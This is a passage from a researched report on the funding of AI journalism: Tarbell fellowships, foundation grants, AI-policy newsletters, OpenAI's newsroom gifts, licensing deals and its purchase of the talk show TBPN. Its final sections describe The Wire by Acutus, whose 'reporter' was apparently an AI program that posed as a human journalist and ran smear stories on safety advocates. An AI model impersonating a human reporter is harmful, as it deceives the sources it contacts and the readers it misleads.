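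Bernath gave three reasons for funding a range of views. First, Tarbell was probably wrong about some things and would never find out if it supported only people who agreed with it. Second, if it filled newsrooms with reporters convinced of extinction risk, people would accuse it of manipulating journalism, "and they'd be right". Third, editors wanted far more stories about ordinary AI topics than about extinction.

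Only the first reason is about finding the truth. The second is partly about reputation, since Bernath feared that a scandal would damage the whole effort to reduce extinction risk from AI. The third would no longer apply if editors' tastes changed. A sceptic could therefore read the post as a strategy for an organisation that still wants its own view to win. But reporting funded for strategic reasons can still be independent if the donor keeps to the policy when a story goes against it. The people and work Tarbell has funded are better evidence of whether it does this than a forum post.

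Bernath also argued that Tarbell concentrates on established newspapers and magazines, even though so many people get their news elsewhere, because podcasters and people on social media mostly discuss events that a professional reporter has already checked. He found it hard to combine the cultures of effective altruism and journalism at Tarbell. Effective altruists like to declare their beliefs and act on them openly, but such declarations look like bias to journalists.

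The sharpest objection came from a reader of the early 2025 post, whose author had complained that many outlets treated talk of human-level AI as marketing hype. The reader replied that it would be a huge mistake to support only journalists who expected rapid progress. The reader argued that doubt about rapid progress was a valid view and that sceptical blogs usefully collected AI's failures, and added that excluding those bloggers would be foolish for anyone who wanted a coalition against AI's harms.

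The author called this fair and accepted that the hype claim had some basis, but still thought that most articles either embraced the companies' claims or dismissed them entirely. A second reader agreed, and thought the problem was a lack of reasons rather than extreme conclusions. This reader thought an article calling AI fancy autocomplete could be excellent if it was well argued, as could one predicting an explosion in AI's abilities by 2027. A third reader suspected that some journalists were too sceptical even to look at the arguments.

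The wording Tarbell used to recruit fellows gave the objection some support. For 2025, it described its ideal applicants as people "concerned about the potential risks of advanced artificial intelligence". For 2026, it described them as people "thinking deeply about the implications of transformative artificial intelligence", which could include a well-informed sceptic. Tarbell also dropped a sentence that said people who want to reduce AI risk neglect journalism. It is unclear whether the criticism prompted these changes, and the new wording is still about transformative AI.

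Tarbell has also pitched itself differently to different donors. It stressed to users of Manifund, a site where many AI safety donors fund projects, that advanced AI could arrive in 5 to 20 years. On a general fundraising site, it said the AI companies' ambitions might be marketing hype, and it listed deepfake nudes, biased algorithms and scams alongside the risk of extinction. Fundraisers commonly tailor their pitches, and these two don't contradict each other, but the Manifund pitch makes the organisation sound narrower.

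### What people in the movement thought of it

In September 2025, Marius Hobbhahn recommended a $10,000 donation in a review listed under Tarbell Center in Manifund's database of AI safety grants. Hobbhahn co-founded Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, and had dealt with several fellows as a source. He wrote that the fellows had read the papers they asked about, that their articles had far fewer factual errors than he was used to, and that they often did better than more senior colleagues. He added that they didn't necessarily share his opinions and often asked critical questions.

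A scientist is well placed to notice mistakes in stories about his own work, so his impression is some evidence. But it is only one person's, and he works in the field that Tarbell's donors want reporters to take seriously. A company, or people who feel its product has harmed them, might judge the same reporters differently.

Marcus Abramovitch, another donor, called himself a fan in October 2025 and gave money, but he worried that Tarbell wanted to grow extremely quickly and hadn't been very cost-effective, though he admitted he hadn't done many calculations. He had some grounds for worrying about growth, since Tarbell had by then raised its target from supporting 1,000 stories by 2029 to 10,000 by 2030. He also disliked Tarbell's matching campaign, in which the Survival and Flourishing Fund promised to match other gifts up to $200,000, and its efforts to raise money beyond Open Philanthropy.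 He thought both would be bad for the movement if every organisation did them. Someone worried about Tarbell's independence would probably welcome the wider fundraising, because having more donors makes each one less powerful.

In November 2025 Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a long-running newsletter on AI, wrote that he wasn't sure the area needed more investment, or that people trying to do this work needed fellowships. He said there was more technology reporting every day and he never had trouble finding material. He still thought a small amount of money could help a person get started, and he would have been fine with Tarbell getting much more. His doubt is a fair challenge to the claim that the area is neglected, but a large supply of AI news is weak evidence that there are enough slow investigations.

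Tarbell's grants pay for reporting, and the outlet decides whether to publish it. Mowshowitz also wrote that Tarbell sponsors "article placement", which is misleading because it suggests buying space for a message.

All three reviewers wanted AI to go safely and were sympathetic to Tarbell from the start. None compared a sample of fellows' articles with other reporters' work. In September 2026 Tarbell returned the $28,650 it had raised through Manifund, including Hobbhahn's and Abramovitch's gifts, because Manifund had decided to hire Caroline Ellison, who had pleaded guilty to fraud over the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX.

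### Omidyar and the Associated Press

Donors worried about other risks also paid for AI reporting in these years. In December 2023 the Omidyar Network, a philanthropic organisation founded by eBay's founder, Pierre Omidyar, announced a $30 million investment. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2023), it was meant to prioritise immediate AI risks over existential ones and to broaden who takes part in debates about AI.

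Eleven weeks later, on February 21, 2024, the Associated Press announced grants from Omidyar and the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, which funds work on AI and data. Roush (2024) reported in *AP to expand coverage of artificial intelligence* that the grants would pay for more AI coverage, including investigations. The agency would also train newsrooms around the world to cover AI on every beat, according to Editor & Publisher's *AP to launch AI training program, coverage expansion with 2 new grants*. Ron Nixon, who oversees AP's investigations and grants, said AI was increasingly part of every area the agency covered.

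AP had used this model for years. Until 2017 its only grants came from the Knight Foundation, but it has since taken money from the Howard Hughes Medical Institute for health and science coverage and from the Lilly Endowment for religion coverage. It had 16 funders when it described these arrangements. AP calls its editorial control "non-negotiable." Because other outlets republish AP's stories, a grant to AP can reach far more readers than a grant to a single newspaper.

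Tarbell has more influence than Omidyar over who does the reporting, because it recruits and trains individual reporters before they reach a newsroom, while Omidyar's money went to an existing one. But Omidyar had also chosen a subject, and had said publicly which of AI's risks it thought deserved priority.

The Ford Foundation was even more explicit about its aim. Its *Pulitzer Center on Crisis Reporting* grant record shows $525,000 for the AI Spotlight Series between April 2024 and September 2026, to train 1,000 journalists. That is $525 per journalist, about a hundredth of one early Tarbell stipend, for much shorter training. Ford wanted the series to refocus policymakers' debate on "real-world stories rather than hypothetical scenarios". Tarbell, recruiting for 2024, had wanted its journalists to "focus the collective conversation on the most important risks from AI". Both wanted journalism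 to shift attention, in roughly opposite directions. The question of whether such an aim compromises reporters applies to both programs.

The Omidyar Network has also supported reporters directly. Its Reporters in Residence programme has given freelancers a monthly stipend and travel money since 2023, and in 2025 it added a Tech Journalism Fund for expensive reporting projects. According to its *Tech Journalism Fund* page, it closed the fund on November 1, 2026 to give a smaller group of reporters deeper and longer support. The residency programme will take applications again in early 2027.

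## 2023 to 2026: publications that specialise in AI policy

Before ChatGPT, few people outside Brussels needed to know the exact wording of an AI law. That changed in 2023, when the US Senate questioned OpenAI's chief executive in May, the US government tightened its limits on chip exports to China in October, and Britain hosted the first international summit on AI safety in November. Legislators then introduced bills, many of them in American states. By August 2025 California alone was debating dozens, and technology lobbyists were spending more time than ever in its capital, according to Axios (2025).

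Brussels needed specialist reporting on AI policy earlier, because the European Commission proposed its AI Act in 2021. Euractiv, a news site that covers EU policy, followed the negotiations draft by draft. Its technology editor, Luca Bertuzzi, obtained working texts, and in January 2024 he published a near-final version before the EU did. This reporting let companies and campaigners outside the negotiations see what negotiators were trading while there was still time to object.

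These readers want details that a newspaper would cut. In June 2026 two members of Congress released a 269-page draft of a federal AI bill. For three years it would override state laws on the "development" of AI models but not those on their "deployment", so a company's lawyers would need to work out which category each of its duties fell into. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* explained this a day after the release. It also reported that, according to a congressional aide, the version the members introduced would add a requirement that companies do whatever outside auditors judged necessary to reduce catastrophic risks.

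### Transformer

Shakeel Hashim began Transformer as a private weekly digest for hundreds of people in government, universities and nonprofits. He opened it to everyone in 2024, and the Tarbell Center's support for his residency kept it free. In his opening post, Hashim called it "unashamedly opinionated", like The Economist, and wrote that AI needed regulation. He also listed his conflicts of interest: Open Philanthropy helped fund his residency, he had advised many AI safety organisations on communications, and he had been head of communications at the Centre for Effective Altruism. Two of his first four articles were about Meta's lobbyists and the head of a group that campaigned against AI regulation.

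The digest gives most stories one sentence and a link. Hashim told Filan that no single newsletter covered everything, because media companies' newsletters mostly point to their own articles and others stick to one area, such as fundraising. Transformer's *What the first AI elections tell us*, an issue from March 2026, covers stories ranging from the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic to a Burger King chatbot that rates employees on friendliness.

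In September 2025 Hashim turned Transformer from a mostly one-person newsletter into a newsroom, announcing three new colleagues. Jasper Jackson, who had run teams at the Guardian and the New Statesman, became managing editor. Celia Ford, who has a doctorate in neuroscience and had worked at Vox, became its reporter in the San Francisco Bay Area. Jamie Condliffe took charge of a new section for outside opinion. Veronica Irwin, who used to cover cryptocurrency policy, now covers Washington, and Oliver Kemp works on finding readers, which brings the staff to six, including Hashim.

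The larger team has broken some important stories. In November 2025, Transformer published a draft executive order against state AI laws, about three weeks before President Trump signed one. The publication had more than 11,000 subscribers by April 2026 and aimed to have more than 20,000 by the end of the year, according to its advertisement for the job that Kemp now holds (Transformer, 2026).

Its most unusual product is a database of political spending, launched in March 2026. Transformer's *About This Tracker* explains that every six hours the software collects new filings from the Federal Election Commission for a chosen list of political action committees (PACs, which raise and spend money on elections) with known ties to the AI industry. It adds up what they spend for and against each candidate and what they transfer to one another. It also counts donations from AI companies' employees,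 after matching the different ways people write their employer's name.

Reporters still have to interpret the filings. On December 1, 2026, Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026) listed a PAC called Building the Future as having spent $2.51 million supporting one candidate, Darline Graham, and having raised nothing. The spending figure was current, but the fundraising figure stopped at September 30. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, had noticed the same gap in October, when the PAC had just spent $400,000 on Graham, and concluded that it must have raised money after the cut-off.

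In the March issue, Irwin used the spending data to compare the strategies of two rival PAC networks. Leading the Future, which opposes strict AI regulation, had put more than $1.2 million behind two Texas candidates who were never in danger of losing, and could then claim two victories. The other network, whose only disclosed donor was Anthropic, had spent its money on closer races. Irwin wasn't sure which strategy was smarter.

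### Declaring a view

Transformer says in its published core views that there is a "non-negligible chance" that society is close to developing AI that would radically reshape it, and a chance that such AI would pose risks to society as a whole. It gives no probability or date, but considers the chances over the coming decades high enough to take seriously.

The newsroom's statement of views is more cautious than what Hashim wrote in 2024, when he was speaking only for himself and said he wanted regulation. It takes no position on regulation, but the publication's articles often do. Hashim called the June 2026 bill the best AI safety bill yet. The lead article in Transformer's *Kimi K3 is no reason for China panic* argued that Washington should keep trying to slow China's AI development. *Trump’s AI stance is politically toxic* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) opened with Hashim's view that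 the president's stance was also "terrible policy".

Transformer's *Editorial standards and ethics* (2025) sets out its rules on money. Its main funder is Coefficient Giving. Funders have no say in which stories the staff write and don't review the articles. Writers must disclose the tie when they report on a funder or interview someone who works for one. Transformer takes no advertising or sponsorship and no payment for articles. Its staff refuse gifts worth more than about $50 and pay their own travel costs when they cover company events.

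Transformer's staff can't own shares in companies they cover, bet on those shares or hold funds that specialise in AI, though they can own broad index funds. Freelancers only have to tell their editor about a conflict, and the editor decides whether to tell readers. A staff reporter whose spouse works at an AI company can't cover that company directly. Casey Newton of Platformer, whose fiancé works at Anthropic, discloses this at the top of his column instead, and he has published an article on using Anthropic's Claude Code, which Transformer's rule would forbid.

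The rules are weaker on looser ties. They exempt friendships and don't mention organisations that share a funder with Transformer. The March 2026 issue disclosed that the Future of Life Institute, which had organised a public declaration on AI, funds Transformer's publisher. The same issue summarised a paper from GovAI, a research group that Open Philanthropy has also funded, but didn't disclose the shared funder, and the rules didn't require it to. But a few donors support many of the researchers, advocates and reporters in this field, so Transformer probably covers organisations that share its funders more often than it covers the funders themselves.

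Every newsroom has some view of which subjects matter, but most don't state theirs, which makes it harder for readers to allow for it. Transformer's statement helps only a little, because many people who doubt the industry's predictions could accept that there is a "non-negligible chance". Readers can learn more from it about why the staff chose the subject than about what they will write.

A better test is how the staff treat people who share their worries, and the record here is fairly good. When Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a ban on new data centres in the name of AI safety, Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem* called their bill "not a well-thought-out piece of legislation". Irwin reported facts that cast doubt on Alex Bores's account of leaving the software company Palantir, although Bores wrote New York's AI safety bill and the industry's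 PACs were attacking him. One of the new newsroom's first articles explained why a team at Britain's AI Security Institute had criticised research into whether AI models scheme against their developers.

These are a few examples from hundreds of articles, and the criticism often rests on the publication's own premise. Hashim complained partly that the data-centre coalition cared too little about existential risk. Someone who thought that risk far-fetched would have started with different questions about the bill. Such people are most likely to appear in the opinion section, whose first article was by Rumman Chowdhury, known for her work on algorithmic bias, and Mala Kumar.

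### Two accounts of California's AI laws

Coverage of California's SB 53 shows how important the choice of subject is. The law, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers of advanced AI to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state. It also protects employees who raise concerns.

A month before Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53, an issue of Axios's paid newsletter for policy professionals listed three state AI laws to watch: Colorado's on algorithmic discrimination, California's on identifying AI-generated content and Tennessee's on imitations of musicians' voices. The issue also previewed a California bill on chatbots, after the parents of a teenager who had died by suicide sued over ChatGPT, but it didn't mention SB 53. Within weeks, Hashim was promoting Ford's first article for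 Transformer, about the fight over SB 53, which he called one of the most important AI bills in the country.

Axios's list of laws included the chatbot measure, which was still a bill, so SB 53's status as a bill probably doesn't explain why it was left out. More likely, the reporters had different ideas of what was important. All four of Axios's choices were about harm that people could already point to, while SB 53 is mainly about disasters that haven't happened. ProPublica and Future Perfect had divided the subject in much the same way years earlier. Both newsletters were written for people who work in policy, so a difference in audience doesn't explain the omission. One issue is a small sample, though, and Axios has other newsletters.

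Axios was more useful to a newcomer because it explained in a sentence or two what each law required and covered some of the politics. Colorado legislators had just delayed their law to June 30, 2026 and given up on strengthening it, which Axios took as a clear example of the technology lobby's power over state policy.

Transformer gave a fuller account of what happened to SB 53 afterwards. In December 2025 it reported that New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, was proposing to delete all the text of her state's AI safety bill and replace it with SB 53's wording. Six months later it compared the transparency rules in the draft federal bill with California's and New York's, and judged the bill's audit requirements stronger than those Illinois had just passed. Regular readers could follow how one state's law became a model for others. But the article on the federal bill didn't explain what SB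 53 requires, so new readers would have had to look it up.

### Other publications and who pays for them

Transformer is free because donors pay for it. Most of its competitors rely on subscribers, advertisers or a larger company:

| Publication | Main readers | Price | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Decision-makers | Free | Tarbell Center |
| Politico Pro | Policymakers, executives, advocates | $12,000 to $15,000 a year for a base subscription in early 2025 | Axel Springer |
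| Punchbowl's Premium Policy: Tech | Lobbyists and companies' policy staff | From $1,200 a year in late 2025 | Punchbowl News |
| Axios AI+ Government | People who follow AI and government | Free | Cox Enterprises |
| Platformer | Executives, policy and communications staff | One free column a week, the rest paid | Casey Newton |
| Understanding AI | People curious about AI | Partly free | Timothy B. Lee |

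Politico has expanded fastest. Roush (2026) reported in *Politico launches Decoded, a tech policy coverage initiative* that Decoded would draw on nearly 50 journalists in cities including Washington, Sacramento, London and Brussels, with a daily newsletter from October 5. Jonathan Greenberger, Politico's editor-in-chief, said Decoded was about technologies "more powerful than anything humanity has ever experienced". He was promoting a product, but he didn't need to please an AI safety donor, and his claim about AI is much stronger than anything in Transformer's statement of views.

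Decoded focuses more on who holds power than on what a clause means. In November, *Rahm eyes Anthropic's IPO windfall* (Sutton, McHugh and colleagues) led with an interview about taxes with a possible presidential candidate and listed the well-known people who appeared further down. Politico charges for newsletters on narrower subjects. *Politico is launching a tech legal newsletter* (Roush, 2026) described Code & Counsel, which is for lawyers and executives who advise technology companies. *POLITICO Launches The Enforcers by POLITICO, New Franchise Covering State Attorneys General* (Beckman, 2026) announced a newsletter about the state attorneys general who sue those companies. Both are free at first, but in 2027 readers will need to subscribe to them or to Politico Pro.

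Axios, by contrast, closed its paid policy service. *Axios’ Quiet Retreat* (Darcy, 2025) reported the closure and called it a stumble in the company's attempt to make money from inside information. The service's last issue was the one that left out SB 53. Two weeks later its reporters, Ashley Gold and Maria Curi, started a free weekly newsletter, *AI+ Government*, and Axios still listed Curi as its author in June 2026. Demand for AI policy news was growing throughout this period, but that evidently wasn't enough to keep every paid service open.

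Punchbowl News, which covers Congress, charges at least $1,200 a year for its technology service and $350 for its general one. Its sales page carries praise from a policy employee at General Motors and from two people at lobbying firms. American Edge, a Facebook-funded group with its own interest in policy, sponsored the launch of the technology coverage, according to Nieman Lab's *Punchbowl News is expanding into tech policy* (2024).

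General newsrooms were shrinking at the same time. Politico cut 3% of its staff in January 2026. *Why audio and video is ‘big part’ of Politico growth strategy* (Brooker, 2026) estimated that ten of the jobs cut were in the newsroom, and reported that Politico had offered buyouts to staff on its magazine, central editing desk, and graphics and data teams, among others. Since Axel Springer bought Politico in 2021, the company has concentrated on its premium subscription brands, according to Semafor's *Politico folds E&E News ahead of broader energy push*.

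In 2025 the Washington Post launched WP Intelligence, which sells research and briefings to business and policy leaders and has AI and technology as one of its four subjects, according to Asymmetrix Intelligence's *Leading publisher loses $77m and develops an intelligence product*. On February 12, 2026, Harvard Kennedy School published an analysis of what staff cuts at the Post meant for the media. Thirteen days later, Roush (2026) reported in *Washington Post Intelligence hires Guggenheim to write AI/tech policy newsletter* that WP Intelligence had hired a Politico reporter to write about AI policy. The timing doesn't show that the cuts paid for the new job, but the Post still thought it could sell AI policy news to professionals while it was losing money.

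Smaller publications depend more on one person's knowledge. Jordan Schneider's ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast, covers Chinese technology and American policy towards it, and uses Chinese-language sources that few reporters in Washington can read. That makes it useful to people working on export controls, who need to know how good Chinese chips and models are.

Newton changed Platformer's format in April 2026. He described getting an excellent tip and feeling something close to dread, because he had a column to write and no time to make the calls. He also wrote that AI was taking over part of his job, because a tool he had built to summarise the day's technology news found interesting stories about as well as he did. So he dropped his list of links and stopped promising paying readers three columns a week. They now get a regular column, a Thursday notebook, and reporting whenever he has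 some. Free readers get one column a week. Platformer also sells sponsorship, and the issue announcing the changes carried an advertisement for an AI tool.

If Newton is right, Transformer has a problem, because it was founded to provide a list of links with a sentence on each. Its subscriber numbers kept growing after AI tools could produce such lists, but it was also paying for advertisements on LinkedIn, so the growth is weak evidence against him. Its original reporting and spending tracker would be harder to replace.

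Understanding AI is the clearest case of a newsroom taking over a reporter's pay from a donor. Timothy B. Lee, who has a master's degree in computer science and used to write for the Washington Post, Vox and Ars Technica, runs it full time. Reason's *Understanding AI Helps Separate the Sci From the Fi* praised him for treating AI "like a normal newsworthy subject". Tarbell paid for the work of Lee's colleague Kai Williams until Lee hired him. Lee told subscribers in Understanding AI's *We're building a different kind of AI newsroom* that their money now paid Williams's salary.

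Lee had already written, in *About Timothy B. Lee*, that he had no outside investors or donors and wanted the newsletter to be supported entirely by readers. While Tarbell was paying Williams, readers funded Lee's own income but not all of the newsletter's reporting. Hiring Williams brought Lee closer to his goal. It also shows that a small publication can sometimes afford to keep a fellow, though one case is little evidence of how often.

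### Insiders and the public

Most of these publications openly serve insiders. Politico sells Pro to policy and government relations professionals. Transformer's mission is to inform "decision makers". When it advertised for a head of audience, it mentioned its growth in Washington and its campaigns on LinkedIn, which is better for reaching professionals than the general public. It had 11,000 subscribers in April, less than 1% of the 1.3 million who get the free editions of Politico's Playbook newsletters, which are themselves aimed at people who follow politics closely.

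A small audience can still have a large effect if it includes the people who write laws or the news. Hashim told Filan in 2024 that many journalists and quite a lot of policymakers read Transformer, but this is his impression, and no published breakdown of the readership confirms it. In September 2026 he also made his case against Trump's AI policy in the Guardian, which has far more readers than Transformer.

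Some reporting from the paid services also reaches people who don't subscribe. In July 2026 Transformer quoted WP Intelligence on a rumoured plan to speed American models to market if they were no more capable than the leading Chinese open ones, so Transformer's readers got the main point for free. Senator John Hickenlooper's website hosts a publicly available printout of a Politico Pro newsletter (Politico, 2024) with an item on AI and science. But subscribers had the news first, and early warning is much of what lobbyists pay for.

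## 2023 to 2026: AI companies and their allies as funders of news

OpenAI has given newsrooms cash and software, licensed their articles and bought a daily talk show. Its president is a major donor to Leading the Future, a political group that dropped a contractor for using a news site apparently written by AI.

### Grants for tools and local news

OpenAI made its first large gift to local news in 2023, to the American Journalism Project, a nonprofit that funds local newsrooms. It renewed the gift in July 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI renews $5M bet on local news*. These are OpenAI's main gifts since 2023, one of them made jointly with Microsoft:

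| Year | Recipient | Cash | Software credits | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | American Journalism Project | $5 million | $5 million | AI tools for nonprofit local newsrooms |
| 2023 | New York University | $395,000 | None announced | Workshops and papers on journalism ethics |
| 2024 | Lenfest Institute | $2.5 million from OpenAI, $2.5 million from Microsoft | The same again from each | AI specialists at city newspapers |
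| 2025 | Axios | Undisclosed | Some AI tools, value undisclosed | Four local newsrooms for three years |
| 2026 | American Journalism Project | $5 million | $3 million | Shared AI tools, and grants to more newsrooms |

Credits are prepaid use of the donor's own products. They probably cost OpenAI less than their face value, and they save a newsroom money only if it would have bought the software anyway. They also get staff used to a product that the newsroom may later have to pay for. Excluding credits and the Axios deal, OpenAI's gifts in the table total about $12.9 million, somewhat more than the $10 million the Tarbell Center plans to give newsrooms by the end of 2027.

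None of this money is meant for reporting on AI companies. Axios reported that each newspaper in the Lenfest programme received $500,000 to employ an "AI fellow" for two years. Unlike Tarbell's fellows, who write stories, these fellows build tools. OpenAI (2024) listed the first projects. Newsday, on Long Island, planned to summarise public data for its journalists and readers, and for businesses as a marketing service. Chicago Public Media wanted to use AI for transcription and translation. Newsrooms supported by the American Journalism Project have used AI for fundraising, data analysis and providing information to residents.

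The New York University initiative came closest to dealing with journalism about AI. Stephen Adler, a former editor-in-chief of Reuters, was to lead discussions on several ethical problems, including how journalists should handle AI. The university's journalism institute added $50,000, according to Axios' *OpenAI funds new journalism ethics initiative*, so OpenAI supplied almost 90% of the announced budget.

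OpenAI paid for newsrooms directly for the first time when it funded four at Axios, Nieman Lab reported. They are in Pittsburgh, Kansas City, Boulder and Huntsville, and cover those cities. The Pittsburgh newsroom was to start with three reporters. OpenAI was also expanding a training programme with WAN-IFRA, a global trade group for news publishers, to 128 newsrooms in Europe, Asia and Latin America.

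Tom Rubin, OpenAI's chief of intellectual property and content, told Axios that the local news deals fit the company's mission and "demonstrate that the technology can benefit society." When the Lenfest programme began, he called local news especially vulnerable. Axios's article on the ethics grant gave a more commercial motive, which could also be true, that OpenAI relies on good journalism to train its models.

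### Why a conflict can still arise

A local newspaper that takes a grant for an AI search tool may also have to report on a data centre, a school's chatbot or the police department's use of AI. Its managers may find it awkward to publish evidence that AI tools work badly after telling readers and donors how useful their own is. They may also want the grant renewed. OpenAI evidently thinks outside money can affect coverage, since it complained to NBC News about donor-funded AI reporting.

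The sums could matter to a small newsroom, but a big city newspaper could lose its AI fellow without much trouble. The American Journalism Project passed money from OpenAI's first gift to 31 organisations, an average of at most about $161,000 each. That is almost a third of the median annual revenue among members of the Institute for Nonprofit News, although the newsrooms the project supports may well be larger.

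Intermediaries give newsrooms some protection from funders. The American Journalism Project awards its own grants, and the Lenfest Institute ran the application process for its programme, so newsrooms don't have to ask OpenAI for money. But Nota, one of the two firms that helped Lenfest choose projects, provides AI tools to newsrooms and so has an interest in their using more AI. The Lenfest deal gave neither of the companies funding it a licence to the newspapers' articles.

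OpenAI funds four Axios newsrooms directly. Axios's chief executive, Jim VandeHei, told Nieman Lab that the arrangement was "purely additive", that nothing Axios did depended on OpenAI, and that he planned to keep the newsrooms open if the funding stopped. He also said that a local newsroom takes about three years to approach profitability, which is how long OpenAI is paying. The new newsrooms probably depend on OpenAI at first, then, even if the rest of Axios doesn't. Axios hasn't published the sum, so readers can't judge how much losing it would affect the company.

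Axios disclosed the deal in its article on the 2026 renewal, which ends with a note about the licensing agreement and the local newsrooms and adds that Axios has editorial independence. The article was an exclusive that quoted only an OpenAI executive and the head of the recipient organisation, though it mentioned newspapers' lawsuits against OpenAI. Its tone was friendly, but Axios covered the New York University grant in 2023 and the Lenfest programme in 2024 in much the same way, before it had any deal with OpenAI. Friendly coverage of gifts to journalism seems to be normal at Axios, so the money may not explain the tone. Three short articles are not enough to tell whether OpenAI's money has changed how Axios covers harder subjects.

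### Licensing

Licensing deals tie far more outlets to AI companies than gifts do. In these deals, an outlet lets an AI company use its articles, usually in return for money, software or both. For example, ChatGPT can answer a question with a summary of an Axios story, quotes and a link. By the time of the Axios deal in 2025, Nieman Lab counted 19 publishers and news organisations with ties to OpenAI, including The Atlantic, Le Monde and the Associated Press. The Associated Press also takes foundation money to cover AI. One deal with Hearst covered 40 local newspapers.

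A licence is easier to defend than a gift, because the company is paying for something it uses. VandeHei had earlier mocked publishers for "begging OpenAI and Google for money", but he thought companies that trained on Axios's work probably owed it something. Licensing income still gives a publisher a stake in a company its reporters cover. Publishers that refuse to license can have a stake too. The New York Times and eight newspapers owned by Alden Global Capital are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement and would gain financially if they won. Almost any large newsroom now has some commercial reason to care how OpenAI does, and disclosure should cover lawsuits as well as licences.

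### OpenAI buys a talk show

On April 2, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had bought TBPN, a technology and business talk show that streams live for three hours every weekday. Gold and Stelter report in *OpenAI isn't just buying a podcast* that the Financial Times put the price in the "low hundreds of millions" of dollars and that OpenAI declined to comment on the figure. Even $100 million would be nearly eight times the total of the cash gifts whose size OpenAI has disclosed.

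The price looks high for the size of TBPN's audience, though many of its members are founders, investors and executives. KIOS's *Why OpenAI bought 'SportsCenter for Silicon Valley'* (2026) gives TBPN about 345,000 followers on X and 74,000 subscribers on YouTube. TBPN had a staff of 11, earned $5 million from advertising in 2025 and expected $30 million in 2026, according to The Indian Express' *Sam Altman’s OpenAI just bought popular talk show TBPN*.

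OpenAI (2026) promised that TBPN would continue to choose its guests, run its programming and make its own editorial decisions. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, said in Semafor's *OpenAI’s talk show acquisition points to the industry’s image problem* (2026) that this commitment was part of the purchase agreement. But the show's staff report to Lehane, who runs the company's political work, and the hosts also advise OpenAI on communications and marketing. Most newsrooms would keep editorial work separate from those jobs.

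Lehane argued that the show would serve OpenAI more effectively if people recognised it as independent, which gives the company a reason to keep its promise. He also compared the deal to sponsored content and to sports teams' own channels, which people don't expect to be independent of the sponsor or the team.

Axios' *OpenAI acquires tech talk show TBPN* (2026) quotes a post in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that he didn't expect the show's hosts to "go any easier on us". The hosts, John Coogan and Jordi Hays, may already have been easy on the company. They came from start-ups rather than journalism and bang a gong to celebrate funding rounds, and Altman invested in Coogan's first company more than a decade ago. Martin Peers of The Information called the promise that the show would stay independent irrelevant, because a hard-hitting piece on OpenAI was never "in the show's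 DNA."

I think Peers is mostly right.

A contract that stops OpenAI from interfering with TBPN won't make friendly hosts more critical. Comparing how they covered OpenAI before and after the sale would be a better test of the show's independence than reading the contract. TBPN is also closing its advertising business, which frees the hosts from sponsors but leaves them relying on OpenAI.

OpenAI's newsletter defended the purchase of TBPN by pointing to Microsoft's part in creating MSNBC and to Bloomberg News, which belongs to a financial data company. Gold and Stelter note that the radio maker RCA created NBC in 1926 partly to sell radios. These comparisons show that corporate ownership of news is old, but they are less reassuring about TBPN because its hosts also work on their owner's marketing.

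Other technology owners have been in the news business for longer. Amazon founder Jeff Bezos bought the Washington Post, and Marc Benioff, who runs the software company Salesforce, bought Time. Both were established newsrooms, and neither purchase was mainly about AI.

### The Wire by Acutus

In April 2026 Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the AI policy advocacy group Encode, received an email from "Michael Chen", who said he was a reporter at The Wire by Acutus. Chen wanted a comment for a story about an AI bill in Tennessee. He wrote from a generic address, offered only written questions and gave the article's full title in advance. PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to advanced AI development, had received an email about "escalating anti-AI radicalism" under the same name in February, according to its *Investigation reveals AI is being used to smear safety advocates*.

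Calvin forwarded his email to Tyler Johnston, who runs The Midas Project, an advocacy group that investigates AI companies and publishes Model Republic. Johnston reported in *The reporters at this news site are AI bots* that Acutus had published 94 articles since December 29, 2025, without naming any reporter or editor. The AI detector Pangram classed 69% of them as entirely AI-generated and another 28% as partly so.

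The site's own code was better evidence than the detectors, which make mistakes. Acutus had left parts of its editing system in the files that every visitor's browser downloads. Johnston found a button labelled "Generate Story Draft", a box for background information "for the AI to use", and another for questions that an "AI interviewer" should ask. A public database also held records of an automated review of each article. The median review took 44 seconds from the first correction to the last, and someone usually published the article about ten seconds later. The software had marked 42 of the 94 articles as needing revision, but Acutus published them anyway.

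Chen was therefore probably a program. At least one person seems to have answered such a request. Joseph Fuller, a professor at Harvard Business School, wrote on LinkedIn that he was pleased to share his thoughts with Acutus, which he described as a production of independent journalists.

About 15% of the articles covered AI, and these tended to attack state regulation, Anthropic and critics of the industry. One was about John Sherman, an AI safety advocate who had suggested on his podcast that people would burn down data centres if they understood the risks. Acutus named the clients of Sherman's unrelated video business and said it had asked them whether they would keep working with him.

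### Who was behind it

Johnston linked the site to Leading the Future, a super PAC, which can raise unlimited sums as long as it stays independent of candidates. Fortune (2025) reported that it started in August 2025 with $100 million to support politicians friendly to AI. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife have given it $25 million, and each of the two founders of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz has given the same amount, according to Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*. The super PAC still had $31 million in July 2026, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026).

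Johnston started with X, where he found only four posts linking to Acutus. Patrick Hynes, president of the public relations firm Novus Public Affairs, had written or reposted two of them. Acutus had also quoted Hynes as a source. Its articles often suited Novus's clients, including the drug industry's trade group, PhRMA. One article attacked the companies that manage prescription drug benefits, ten days before President Trump signed a law PhRMA had lobbied for. The article quoted nobody from PhRMA, but its source log listed "PhRMA statements".

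Novus also listed Targeted Victory, a Republican consulting firm, as a client. Targeted Victory's chief executive, Zac Moffatt, co-founded Leading the Future and runs it with Josh Vlasto, a Democratic strategist.

The facts in this chain are mostly public, but the evidence connecting them is circumstantial. Hynes's posts suggest that Novus ran the site, because hardly anyone else had noticed it, but they don't prove it. A client list shows that Targeted Victory hired Novus, but not what for. Johnston wrote that the super PAC "may be" using Acutus, and Landymore, in *AI Agents Linked to OpenAI Are Pretending to Be Human Journalists*, called the links to OpenAI circumstantial and "not a smoking gun".

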